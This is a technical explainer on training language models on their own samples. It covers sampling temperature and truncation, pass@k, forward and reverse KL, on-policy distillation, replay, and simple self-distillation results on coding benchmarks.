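# Training Language Models on Their Own Samples to Map and Reshape Their Behavior

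## How a model produces a sample and learns from one

Training a language model on its own samples means letting the model write text and then adjusting it based on that text. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, and a sample is one continuation picked at random according to those probabilities. A self-sample is a sample used to train or test the model that produced it, or a copy of that model. Training on self-samples changes the model. Observers can also study them without changing the model, to learn, for instance, how often it refuses a certain request or whether it can solve a certain problem at all. The same text can serve both purposes. For example, a company may collect a thousand answers to grade a model and later train on the best of them.

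Training models on model outputs predates today's language models. In self-training, a classifier labels unlabelled examples and then learns from these "pseudo-labels", usually keeping only those it gave with high confidence. Knowledge distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean presented in 2015, trains a student model to match the output probabilities of a larger teacher. In 2022, several methods used text written by language models as training data. STaR trained a model on its own worked solutions that reached the right answer. Self-Instruct had a model invent new instructions and answer them. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic model criticised its own answers against a list of written principles and revised them. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course on training methods, calls this the earliest documented large-scale use of model-written data in training from feedback.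 As of 2026, self-distillation and reinforcement learning on own samples are ordinary parts of training. Self-distillation trains a model to imitate its own outputs, usually ones it produced under a different sampler or prompt. Reinforcement learning on own samples raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, write that reinforcement learning became central to the recipe in 2025. Cursor used self-distillation in a released coding model, described in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Where the model had made a mistake, the engineers inserted a short hint into the text, then trained the model without the hint toward the probabilities it gave with the hint.

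### From scores to a sampled token

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not sum to one, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. A sampler then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The number of possible answers grows very fast with length. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different continuations of just twenty tokens, so any collection of samples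 contains only a tiny fraction of what a model could write.

In one worked example, a customer-support agent has only four possible next tokens, which the model scores as follows: look up the order (2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0), or deny the request (−1.0). How the software gets from these scores to a chosen token depends on a few settings and the order in which it applies them. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) documents that order for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. vLLM applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p, and then makes the random draw.

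Temperature (T) divides every score before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i. Applying temperature T is equivalent to raising each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T, then rescaling the results so they sum to one. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a temperature above 1 flattens it. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one, and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks that token.

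Top-k and top-p are two forms of truncation, which discards unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, adds tokens from most to least probable until their cumulative probability reaches p. After each cut, the sampler rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The table shows the results for the four scores at three temperatures and then, for T = 2, after a top-k of 3 and a top-p of 0.75.

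| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 2, after top-k | after top-k and top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 | 0.491 | 0.640 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 | 0.277 | 0.360 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 | 0.232 | 0 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 | 0 | 0 |

The order of top-k and top-p matters here. After top-k removes the denial, the first two tokens hold 0.768 of the remaining probability. This exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.75, so top-p drops the request for clarification. If top-p had come first, those two tokens would have held only 0.707, and the request for clarification would have been kept.

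To make the draw, the computer generates a number between 0 and 1. In the last column, a number below 0.640 selects "look up the order" and a number above it selects "escalate the case". The number comes from a deterministic algorithm that imitates chance, so the same seed gives the same sample as long as the model, the text and the hardware conditions don't change.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which proposed top-p, explains why samplers cut off improbable tokens. The researchers worked with GPT-2, a small model by today's standards. It fell into loops when they always searched for the most probable text, and drifted into nonsense when they sampled from the full distribution. They attributed the nonsense to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable, that together get picked too often. A fixed k handles this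 badly because hundreds of continuations are reasonable in some places and only one is in others. Top-p keeps many tokens where the distribution is flat and few where it has a sharp peak.

Two terms describe what the settings do. The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability. Softmax gives every token some probability, however small, and no temperature above zero changes that; only truncation removes tokens from the support. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

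H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and largest when all tokens are equally likely. In the example, entropy (using natural logarithms) is 0.48 at T = 0.5, 0.96 at T = 1 and 1.24 at T = 2. The maximum for four tokens is 1.39.

### Samples as evidence

Samples from a model reflect both the model and the sampler. If an evaluator samples the support agent to learn how often it denies a request outright, a denial appears about once in 52 draws at T = 1 and about once in 1,260 at T = 0.5. With top-k set to 3, a denial never appears, so even a million samples without a denial would provide no evidence of the 2 percent probability that the model assigns to it.

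For abilities, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent samples solves a task. If a single sample succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made the measure standard. The paper tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 hand-written problems and used unit tests to decide whether each program worked. A procedure that marks a sample right or wrong, as these tests do, is called a verifier. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with a hundred. One problem printed as an illustration had a success rate of only 0.005 per sample, so by the formula, a hundred samples would include at least one correct program about 39 percent of the time.

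In practice nobody knows p, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that passed, and used

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized batches that contain no correct program, which makes the estimate unbiased. They also found that the best temperature depends on k. For a model with 679 million parameters it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. One attempt should be the model's best guess, while a hundred attempts profit from variety, since one success is enough. A score for "what the model can do" thus always comes with a number of attempts and a temperature attached, and it can change a good deal when either does.

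### Samples as training data

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a chosen dataset. Its standard loss is cross-entropy, which for a prompt x and a training text y₁, y₂, … is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is high where the model gave low probability to the token that came next. Suppose that the support agent in the training text escalates the case, a token with probability 0.202 at T = 1. The loss is then −log 0.202, or 1.60. Training pushes the score of that token up with a strength of 1 − 0.202 = 0.798 and pushes the other three down in proportion to their current probabilities (0.637, 0.142 and 0.019). Any single sample moves the model in this way, but the pushes cancel out on average when the samples come from the model's own unaltered distribution.

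Over a large dataset the target is no longer one token but a distribution, q, of the tokens that follow a given text. Here the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence comes in, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Lambert shows that the cross-entropy between q and p equals H(q) + D(q‖p). Training cannot change H(q), because the data are fixed, so minimising cross-entropy also minimises D(q‖p). This divergence, with the data or teacher distribution q first and the model p second, is the forward KL. It penalises the model for giving little probability to things that occur in the data. The reverse KL, D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), penalises the model for producing things that are unlikely under the target distribution.

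Forward and reverse KL can give very different values. Let q be the last column of the table, the truncated distribution at T = 2, and let p be the untouched model at T = 1. The forward divergence is 0.21, but the reverse divergence is infinite because p gives 16 percent of its probability to two tokens that have zero probability under q. The two divergences also lead to different compromises when a student cannot copy its teacher exactly. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, fit a single bell curve to a teacher distribution with two peaks. Under forward KL, the curve covers both peaks and puts a lot of probability in the valley between them, whereas under reverse KL it covers only one peak. Training with either loss can narrow a model's output distribution a little, and in some conditions many rounds of training on model-written text add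 up to the degradation called model collapse.

The forward KL averages over samples from the teacher and the reverse KL over samples from the student, so which direction is convenient depends on which model generates the text. Training text is on-policy if it comes from the model in its current state. Song and Zheng apply this definition strictly, counting text from an earlier version of the same model as off-policy, just like text from a teacher. A batch of samples therefore becomes off-policy as soon as the model is updated, and rescoring the text does not make it on-policy again. By this standard, the common procedure of sampling a model once, saving the samples and fine-tuning on them is on-policy at most for the first update.

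The distinction matters because errors compound. A student trained only on a teacher's text has never had to continue from one of its own mistakes. Song and Zheng recount a 2011 analysis of imitation learning, which shows that a small error rate ε per step can produce a total error as large as εL² over L steps in the worst case. If an expert corrects the learner in situations the learner itself gets into, that total can drop to εL. Lambert points out that for language models this is more an analogy than a theorem. It also assumes an expert who knows what to do after a mistake.

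In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the samples and a teacher supplies its own probabilities for every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the method at full scale. The developers trained more than ten specialist models by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merged them into one student by having it write answers and minimising its reverse KL to the relevant specialist. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same step with twelve specialists, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) with two. The student learns from its own samples in each case, but this isn't self-distillation in the strict sense because the teachers are separate models.

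Developers differ on how much of the teacher's output distribution to use. The method that takes less compute, which *Motif 3* (2026) reports using, compares only the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to the token the student wrote. The *DeepSeek-V4* team rejected this method as noisy and often unstable, and instead compared probabilities over the entire vocabulary at every position. Song and Zheng also point out that the single-token comparison can show that a token was a poor choice without showing which token would have been better. If the student almost never writes the better token, almost no sample will provide the correction.

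## When training on one's own samples changes a model

When a handful of conditions hold, the updates from training a model on its own samples cancel exactly, so the model does not change on average. The effect of a self-training method depends largely on which of these conditions it breaks.

### Why the pushes cancel

Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens, A, B and C, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. By the same rule as for the support agent, a draw of A pushes the three scores by (1 − 0.6, −0.3, −0.1), or (0.4, −0.3, −0.1), a draw of B by (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1) and a draw of C by (−0.6, −0.3, 0.9). The rare token pushes hardest, but it turns up in only one draw out of ten. For the score of A, the average push is

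0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × (−0.6) = 0

and the sums for B and C are zero too. There is a quicker way to see this. The average push equals the distribution of the training tokens minus the distribution that the model predicts, and here the two are the same, so the result is p − p.

The same holds for complete answers, and for every weight in the network. If p(y) is the probability of an output y, then

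E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) · ∇p(y)/p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of a model's possible outputs add up to one whatever its weights are, so changing the weights cannot change the sum. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that plain self-training gives a model no signal to learn from. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) adds that the argument rules out systematic drift but not all change.

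If the training tokens follow some other distribution q, the average push is q − p. For q to equal p, the samples must come from the same weights that are being trained, with the same prompt. The sampler must not alter the model's distribution, and the samples must not be filtered or reweighted. Even then, the push cancels only when averaged over many samples. *A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the push vanishes whenever the sampler and the loss use the same temperature, even if it isn't 1. Standard training computes its loss at T = 1, so the sampler must use T = 1 too.

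### Four sources of change

The table shows what happens to the three tokens when each condition fails on its own. The probabilities in the row with the hint are invented.

| What produces the training tokens | q(A) | q(B) | q(C) | Average push on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact samples | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| sampler at T = 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 | +0.183, −0.104, −0.078 |
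| sampler at T = 2 | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 | −0.127, +0.034, +0.093 |
| top-k of 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | +0.067, +0.033, −0.100 |
| prompt with a hint that favors B | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.100 | −0.400, +0.400, 0 |
| filter that keeps only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.600, +0.700, −0.100 |
| ten draws that happen to be 7 A, 2 B, 1 C | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | +0.100, −0.100, 0 |

The simplest way to change the model is to alter the sampler. Training on samples drawn at a low temperature raises the probability of the token the model already preferred, and a high temperature lowers it. Truncation raises the probability of the tokens it keeps and lowers that of the rest. Simple self-distillation, the method of Zhang and colleagues, gets its whole learning signal from the altered sampler. Altering the sampler can also do harm. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shortens a model's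 reasoning by training it on fresh samples. At sampling temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6, the answers became far too short and performance dropped or collapsed. At 1.2 and 1.5 the loss kept rising, and training was stable only at 1.0 among the temperatures tried.

Setting T = 1 and turning truncation off may still not give exact samples, because the fast software that generates text can compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Engineers can compensate with importance weighting, which multiplies each sample's push by p/q. This restores the zero average but adds noise. At T = 0.5, for example, a draw of C gets a weight of 4.6, so a few rare samples can dominate a batch. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) finds that the variance becomes large when the temperature is far from 1. If the sampler truncates, weighting cannot correct for the loss of C, because C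 is never sampled.

Altering the prompt has the same effect as altering the sampler, except that the change in q can carry information. When Cursor inserts hints, for example, q is the model's distribution with the hint in its context, and p is its distribution without the hint.

Selection changes q after sampling. It can be a filter, as in the table, or a graded weight, as in reinforcement learning. It can also be accidental. Training programs often divide the loss by the number of tokens, which gives a short answer more weight per token than a long one. In a small example from Li and colleagues, a model gives a one-token answer half the time and otherwise a two-token answer whose second token is certain. If the loss is a sum over tokens, the short answer's samples push its score by 0.25 and the long answer's samples push it by −0.25, so the two cancel. If the loss is an average over tokens,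 the long answer counts half as much, leaving a push of 0.125 toward the short answer.

Sampling noise remains even when everything else is right. The share of A typically differs from 0.6 by about 0.15 with ten draws and by about 0.015 with a thousand. These errors have no preferred direction, but the random steps they cause still move the model away from where it began. Reusing samples moves it further, because two small steps on the same draw move the model twice as far as one step, while two steps on fresh draws partly cancel and typically move it about 1.4 times as far.

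The remaining condition, about the weights, is a special case. Suppose that training has moved the model to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) while the samples still come from an old copy with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The average push is (−0.1, +0.1, 0), directly back toward the old copy. Li and colleagues derive the same pull for full networks when the drift is small. On average, exact samples from an old copy can therefore only pull the model back toward that copy after something else has moved it.

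### Does plain self-training reinforce errors?

Papers on self-distillation often open with a warning that training a model on its own samples can change it. Hao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection*, write that training on raw outputs can reinforce a model's existing errors and quirks of style. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSD*, write that such training can consolidate useful abilities but also amplify errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself*, attribute the danger to the lack of an independent teacher or correct labels.

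On average, the first step of training on a model's exact samples neither reinforces its errors nor corrects them. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer, A, 60 percent of the time. Then 60 percent of its exact samples will contain A, and training on those raises A's probability. Training on the other 40 percent lowers it by the same total amount, so the error rate stays the same. Sampling at a temperature below 1 does reinforce A, but it would do the same if A were right.

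The warning holds up better when applied to self-training as people usually run it. Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions at T = 1 with a top-p of 0.95. They trained it on its answers for two epochs (passes over the data) and repeated the process with each new model for five rounds. The entropy of the answers fell from 0.293 nats in the first batch to 0.117 in the fifth. A top-p of 0.95 removes all other tokens wherever the most likely one already has 95 percent of the probability, which was the case at 73 percent of the steps in the beginning and at 90 percent after five rounds.

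They then removed one possible cause at a time. In the standard loop, 79.5 percent of the entropy remained after each round. With top-p switched off, 85.6 percent remained, and with a single pass over each answer, 94.4 percent. The single pass also halves the amount of training, so they ran a control in which the model saw half of the answers twice, and only 88.1 percent remained. With both changes together, the entropy stayed flat, starting at 0.292 nats and ending at 0.296. They ran this last combination only once, but the result matches what the derivation predicts.

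On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, the standard loop barely changed accuracy, which went from 57.3 to 56.7 percent. Among the fifth of answers in which the model was most confident, however, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.0 percent. The loop added few new mistakes, but more of the model's mistakes were among its most confident answers. Even the run with flat entropy lowered the model's confidence on the multiple-choice questions, which it had not been trained on.

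Two other experiments with samples at T = 1 gave different results, in opposite directions. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on fresh samples with both temperatures at 1. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks, over 1, 8 and 32 attempts, rose from 38.2 to 44.6 when measured at the same temperature. (A schedule that started with a colder sampler reached 55.0.) An ideal version of the procedure should have produced no systematic gain. Their program averages the loss over tokens, so it accidentally favors short answers, as described above, though they do not go so far as to name this as the cause.

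The other result, reported in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, is a loss of performance. The company, an AI developer, sampled answers from Qwen3-32B at T = 1 and fine-tuned the same model on them. At every practical learning rate, the model got worse at IF-eval, a test of following explicit instructions. Thinking Machines suggests that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so training moves the model, after which the samples are off-policy and errors build up. The first half of this explanation seems stronger than the second, because stale samples should on average pull the model back toward its original distribution. Noise alone could cause the loss, since instruction-following is carefully tuned and a random change to a well-tuned model is more likely to hurt than help. Thinking Machines did not test its explanation. An obvious test would be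 to use larger batches and draw fresh samples at every step.

### Telling the methods apart

Self-distillation, ordinary distillation, reinforcement learning and replay can all involve text that a model wrote itself. We can distinguish them fairly well by asking whose text it is and what makes q differ from p.

| Method | Who writes the training text | Why q differs from p |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-training | the model | only through noise |
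| Self-distillation | the model | other sampler or other prompt |
| Ordinary distillation | a separate teacher, or the student in the on-policy form | the teacher has other weights |
| Reinforcement learning | the model in its current state | reward selects among samples |
| Replay | the model before the new training, or its original data | the new task has moved the model |

Wang and colleagues describe the teacher in self-distillation as another view of the learner, such as an earlier checkpoint or the same model with more information in its prompt. Jin and colleagues, for instance, give the student only the question and give the teacher the correct answer as well. Otherwise, the method is the same as on-policy distillation. If the teacher is the current model without extra information, it is identical to the student, so the student has nothing to learn from it.

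With a separate teacher, q and p differ from the start, even if the two models are closely related. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, it mixed in general chat data to preserve the model's conversational skill. Answers sampled from Qwen3-8B itself preserved that skill better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. The larger model writes better answers by most measures, but training on them pushes the smaller model in some direction, while training on its own answers does not.

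Reinforcement learning keeps the model's own exact samples and multiplies each push by a reward. Suppose B is the right answer in the example and has a reward of 1, while A and C have a reward of 0. The average push is then (−0.18, +0.21, −0.03), which is 0.3 times the push from the filter that keeps only B, where 0.3 is the probability that a sample passes. For a single question, training on correct samples and reinforcement learning therefore start out in the same direction. They later diverge because reinforcement learning draws new samples from the changed model and filtered fine-tuning usually does not.

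Replay is an old remedy for forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during training on something new. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) traces it to a 1995 proposal to rehearse old examples and a 2017 method that used a generative model to produce such examples. A language model can generate these examples itself. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) sampled from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, prompting it only with the marker that opens a text. The samples included the title of a clinical trial, a discussion of Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program. They then taught the model Verilog, a language for describing hardware, while penalizing any change in its predictions on those samples. The model's scores on science and general-knowledge tests barely fell.

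This works so well because the replayed samples have an average gradient of zero at the first step, so they don't interfere with the new task. Once the new task has moved the model, their gradient moves it back toward its original behavior. Text from other sources lacks this property. When Marek and colleagues replayed text from another developer's training data with the ordinary next-token loss, the model forgot more than it did without any replay. On the model's own samples, that loss has the same expected gradient as a KL penalty, but it is noisier because it uses one sampled token instead of the whole distribution. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes combining both kinds of replay, using stored examples from the original training data of Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, and new outputs from the unmodified model.

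Some procedures are borderline cases of training on a model's own samples. One common recipe samples answers from the initial model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them for several epochs. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compares two epochs of this recipe with reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen models. For a similar gain on the target task, the models lost much more of their other abilities when trained on the fixed samples. Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, but in most of the settings it still caused less forgetting without the penalty. Redrawing the samples at the start of each epoch also reduced forgetting substantially. Using fresh samples therefore seems to matter more for limiting forgetting than the reward or the penalty.

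*TMS* (2026) suggests a reason. As a model changes, it often finds correct answers worded differently from the stored one, and the loss keeps pushing it back toward the stored wording. In a test on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss on the training answers fell throughout, while the loss on held-out answers fell at first and then rose. These were reference answers, but a fixed set of self-samples can have the same problem. Sampling from the model guarantees that the updates from unfiltered samples balance out only at the first step, so after many epochs the set is like any other dataset.

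Even newly generated samples can come from the wrong weights. Li and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same prompts, temperatures and optimizer settings. One copy trained on new answers from its current weights, the other on new answers from the frozen initial model. The first solved 65.0 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, on a single attempt, and the second solved 40.7 percent. In both runs the sampling temperature started low and rose to 1. At a temperature of 1, training on the frozen model's answers only pulls the copy back toward the initial model. That would explain the poor result, although Li and colleagues caution that they have not shown this to be the cause.

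Sometimes a developer wants to move a model back toward an earlier version of itself. Training on the company documents had lowered Qwen3-8B's IF-eval score from 85 to 79 percent, even with chat data mixed in. Thinking Machines then had the changed model write answers to general prompts and trained it toward the probabilities that the original Qwen3-8B gave to each token. The score rose to 83 percent, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents. This method is on-policy distillation with an earlier version of the model as the teacher, and it serves the same purpose as replay.

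## How sampling temperature and truncation shape what is learned

Changing the sampler is the simplest way to make training on self-samples affect the model, because it needs no hint, reward or second model. In theory, given enough data and training, the model should learn the distribution that the sampler produced.

The earlier example model gives tokens A, B and C the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 the sampler squares these and rescales, so the training target is (0.783, 0.196, 0.022) and only A gains. At T = 2 it takes square roots and rescales, so the target is (0.473, 0.334, 0.193). A loses, B gains a little and C almost doubles. In this example, a token gains at T = 0.5 if its original probability is above a threshold of 0.46, and at T = 2 if it is below a threshold of 0.37.

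In a real vocabulary, a high temperature raises the probability of all the rare tokens at once, a problem that is easy to miss in an example with three tokens. Whether training on high-temperature samples helps or ruins a model therefore depends a good deal on truncation.

### Simple self-distillation

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Apple reported that a model can get better at programming by training on its own unchecked answers. They took about 10,000 competition problems and had each model write one solution per problem, at a chosen temperature and truncation. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs but never ran the code. Then they fine-tuned each model on its remaining answers, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

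They did this with six models. Three are "instruct" models, which answer directly, and three are "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning first. GPT-OSS-20B is counted as a thinking model here. They tested the models on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems: v6 (131 problems) and v5 (374 problems). The table gives percentages before and after training.

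| Model | Training sampler (T, top-k, top-p) | v6, pass@1 | v6, pass@5 | v5, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8, 20, 0.8 | 12.7 → 16.2 | 23.0 → 24.0 | 12.7 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6, 20, 0.8 | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 | 34.3 → 45.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6, 20, 0.8 | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 | 45.8 → 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1, 20, 0.95 | 54.5 → 57.8 | 67.5 → 71.4 | 59.6 → 63.1 |
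| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2, 20, 0.95 | 66.1 → 68.2 | 76.7 → 80.2 | 69.1 → 69.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2, none, none | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 | 67.6 → 70.7 |

The two Qwen instruct models gained a lot on both versions. The smallest gains, such as 0.8 points for Llama and for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on v5, could be due to chance. Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved mostly on the harder problems. On hard problems, its pass@1 rose from 18.3 to 33.6 percent and its pass@5 from 31.1 to 54.1 percent. On easy problems, its pass@1 rose from 84.5 to 91.0 percent.

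In all four Qwen models, pass@5 rose more than pass@1 on v6. Extra attempts therefore became more useful, whereas they would have become less useful if training had only made each model more likely to repeat its most common answer. The solutions must have stayed varied or become more varied. GPT-OSS-20B is an exception, as its pass@5 on v5 fell slightly, from 83.4 to 82.1 percent.

### Locks and forks

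Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by dividing the positions in a program into two kinds. At a "lock", only one token is right. After `if n ==`, for instance, the program needs a particular value. The model usually gives that value the most probability, but thousands of wrong tokens still share some. At a "fork", several tokens are reasonable and lead to different solutions. A function body, for example, might begin with a loop or a recursive call.

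No single sampling temperature suits both locks and forks. A low temperature keeps wrong tokens out at locks but makes the model take the same branch at nearly every fork. A high temperature varies the choices at forks but also lets wrong tokens through at locks, where one wrong token can break a program.

Invented numbers can illustrate the training target at a lock and at a fork. At the lock, the right token has a probability of 0.90, and 10,000 wrong ones share the remaining 0.10 equally. At the fork, five sensible options have probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.20. The last column shows the result of applying the sampler that the Apple team used for the Qwen instruct models.

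| Position and token | Original model | T = 1.6 only | T = 1.6, top-k 20, top-p 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock: right token | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Lock: all others together | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Fork: four best options | 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.34, 0.27, 0.22, 0.17 |
| Fork: fifth option | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Fork: all others together | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0 |

Without truncation, a high temperature gives almost all the probability to rare tokens. With top-p truncation, the same temperature leaves only one token at the lock and four at the fork, and the four probabilities are closer together than before. The cutoff adapts to each position automatically, so the positions don't need to be labeled. But truncation also removes the fork's fifth option, and if a hard problem needed that branch, training pushes the model away from it.

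Zhang and colleagues also built a toy model with sixteen tokens in which a run succeeds only if it gets through an opening choice, one fork and three locks. At each lock, the right token has a probability of 0.75. Training with T = 0.9 and a top-p of 0.85 raises this to 0.948, and the chance of passing all three locks from 42 to 85 percent. Because the locks are then more reliable, the sampler can use a higher temperature at the fork. At their best temperatures, the original model succeeds 8.3 percent of the time (T = 0.64) and the trained model 13.8 percent (T = 2.09).

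The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-30B-Instruct. After training, the top-ranked tokens held more of the total probability. Raising the temperature also left more tokens available after truncation than it did in the original model, where often only one remained.

### The loss in three parts

The training loss itself is plain cross-entropy, but it can be split into parts that match this account. Let S be the set of tokens that survive truncation at some position, K the total probability that the model being trained gives to S, and p_S that model's distribution within S, rescaled to sum to one. Then

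L = −log K + (1 − T) · R(p_S) + T · D(q‖p_S,T) + constant

Here q is the training target, p_S,T is p_S after applying temperature T, and D is the KL divergence. R is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, a relative of ordinary entropy that gives rare tokens more weight when T is above 1:

R(p) = T/(T − 1) · log Σᵢ pᵢ^(1/T)

With T = 2 and a top-k of 2, C drops out of the three-token example and the target is (0.586, 0.414, 0). A and B have a total probability of 0.9, so the first term is −log 0.9, or 0.105. Training reduces this term by moving C's probability to A and B.

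The second term is −0.664. Its coefficient, 1 − T, is negative here, so training reduces the loss by making A and B more equal. Alone, this term would push them to 50 percent each, but the third term prevents that. The third term is zero at the start, when the model being trained is still the one that wrote the samples, and it grows as A and B even out, until the two effects balance at 0.586 and 0.414. With the constant, 1.357, the terms add up to 0.798, matching the ordinary cross-entropy formula.

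At a lock where only one token survives truncation, there are no probabilities to even out, so only the first term remains. At a fork, all three terms matter. When T is below 1, the second term changes sign and sharpens the distribution. At T = 1 it disappears, and only truncation changes the distribution. Softmax cannot give a token a probability of exactly zero, so the first term never quite reaches zero, and longer training keeps lowering the probability of the discarded tokens.

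### Training and evaluation temperatures multiply

Temperatures applied in sequence multiply, since raising a probability to the power 1/T₁ and then to the power 1/T₂ raises it to 1/(T₁T₂). If a model has perfectly learned its own samples at T = 2, sampling from it at 0.9 is therefore equivalent to sampling from the original at T = 1.8, and sampling from it at 0.5 recovers the original distribution. A further round of training would multiply in another temperature. Truncation cannot be undone in this way, because the sampler cannot restore a token whose probability is zero.

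Zhang and colleagues checked the rule on Qwen3-30B-Instruct without truncation in training, using five training temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0 and evaluation temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. A curve based on the product alone accounted for 75 percent of the variation in scores, with its peak near 1.2. Truncation in training loosened this relation but raised the ceiling. The best run in the search used a training temperature of 2.0, a top-k of 10 and an evaluation temperature of 1.1, and solved 49.7 percent of the problems. (These runs were shorter than the main one, which reached 55.3.)

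In one run, which was meant to fail, the team sampled at T = 2.0 with no truncation, and the model wrote mostly gibberish. One sample begins as sensible Python but turns into a mixture of languages by line 13. About 62 percent of the samples contained no extractable code. The final training loss was 11.29, not far below the 11.9 expected from guessing uniformly among the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary.

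Training on this text still raised pass@1 from 42.4 to 48.1 percent and pass@5 from 53.5 to 64.0. These scores come from the best of 100 combinations of checkpoint and evaluation temperature, chosen on the benchmark itself, so they somewhat overstate the gain. But 62 of the 100 combinations beat the original model, and the good ones were clustered together. The gain also depended on truncation at evaluation, which removed rare tokens that training had made more likely, and at an evaluation temperature of 1.3 the score fell below the original model's. Correct programs in the training data seem unlikely to be the main cause of this improvement, and the change in the probabilities is a much better explanation.

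### Could a different decoder do the same?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a better sampler cannot replace the training, as it could if training only taught the model to imitate a sampler. They support this with an experiment and a proof.

The experiment varied the temperature of the untrained models and otherwise followed the developers' recommended sampling settings. Temperature made little difference, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3 and 43.5 percent. At its best temperature, it was still 11.8 points behind the trained model. The gap was 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 2.2 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 1.1 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The large gains therefore can't be explained by the original models running at the wrong temperature.

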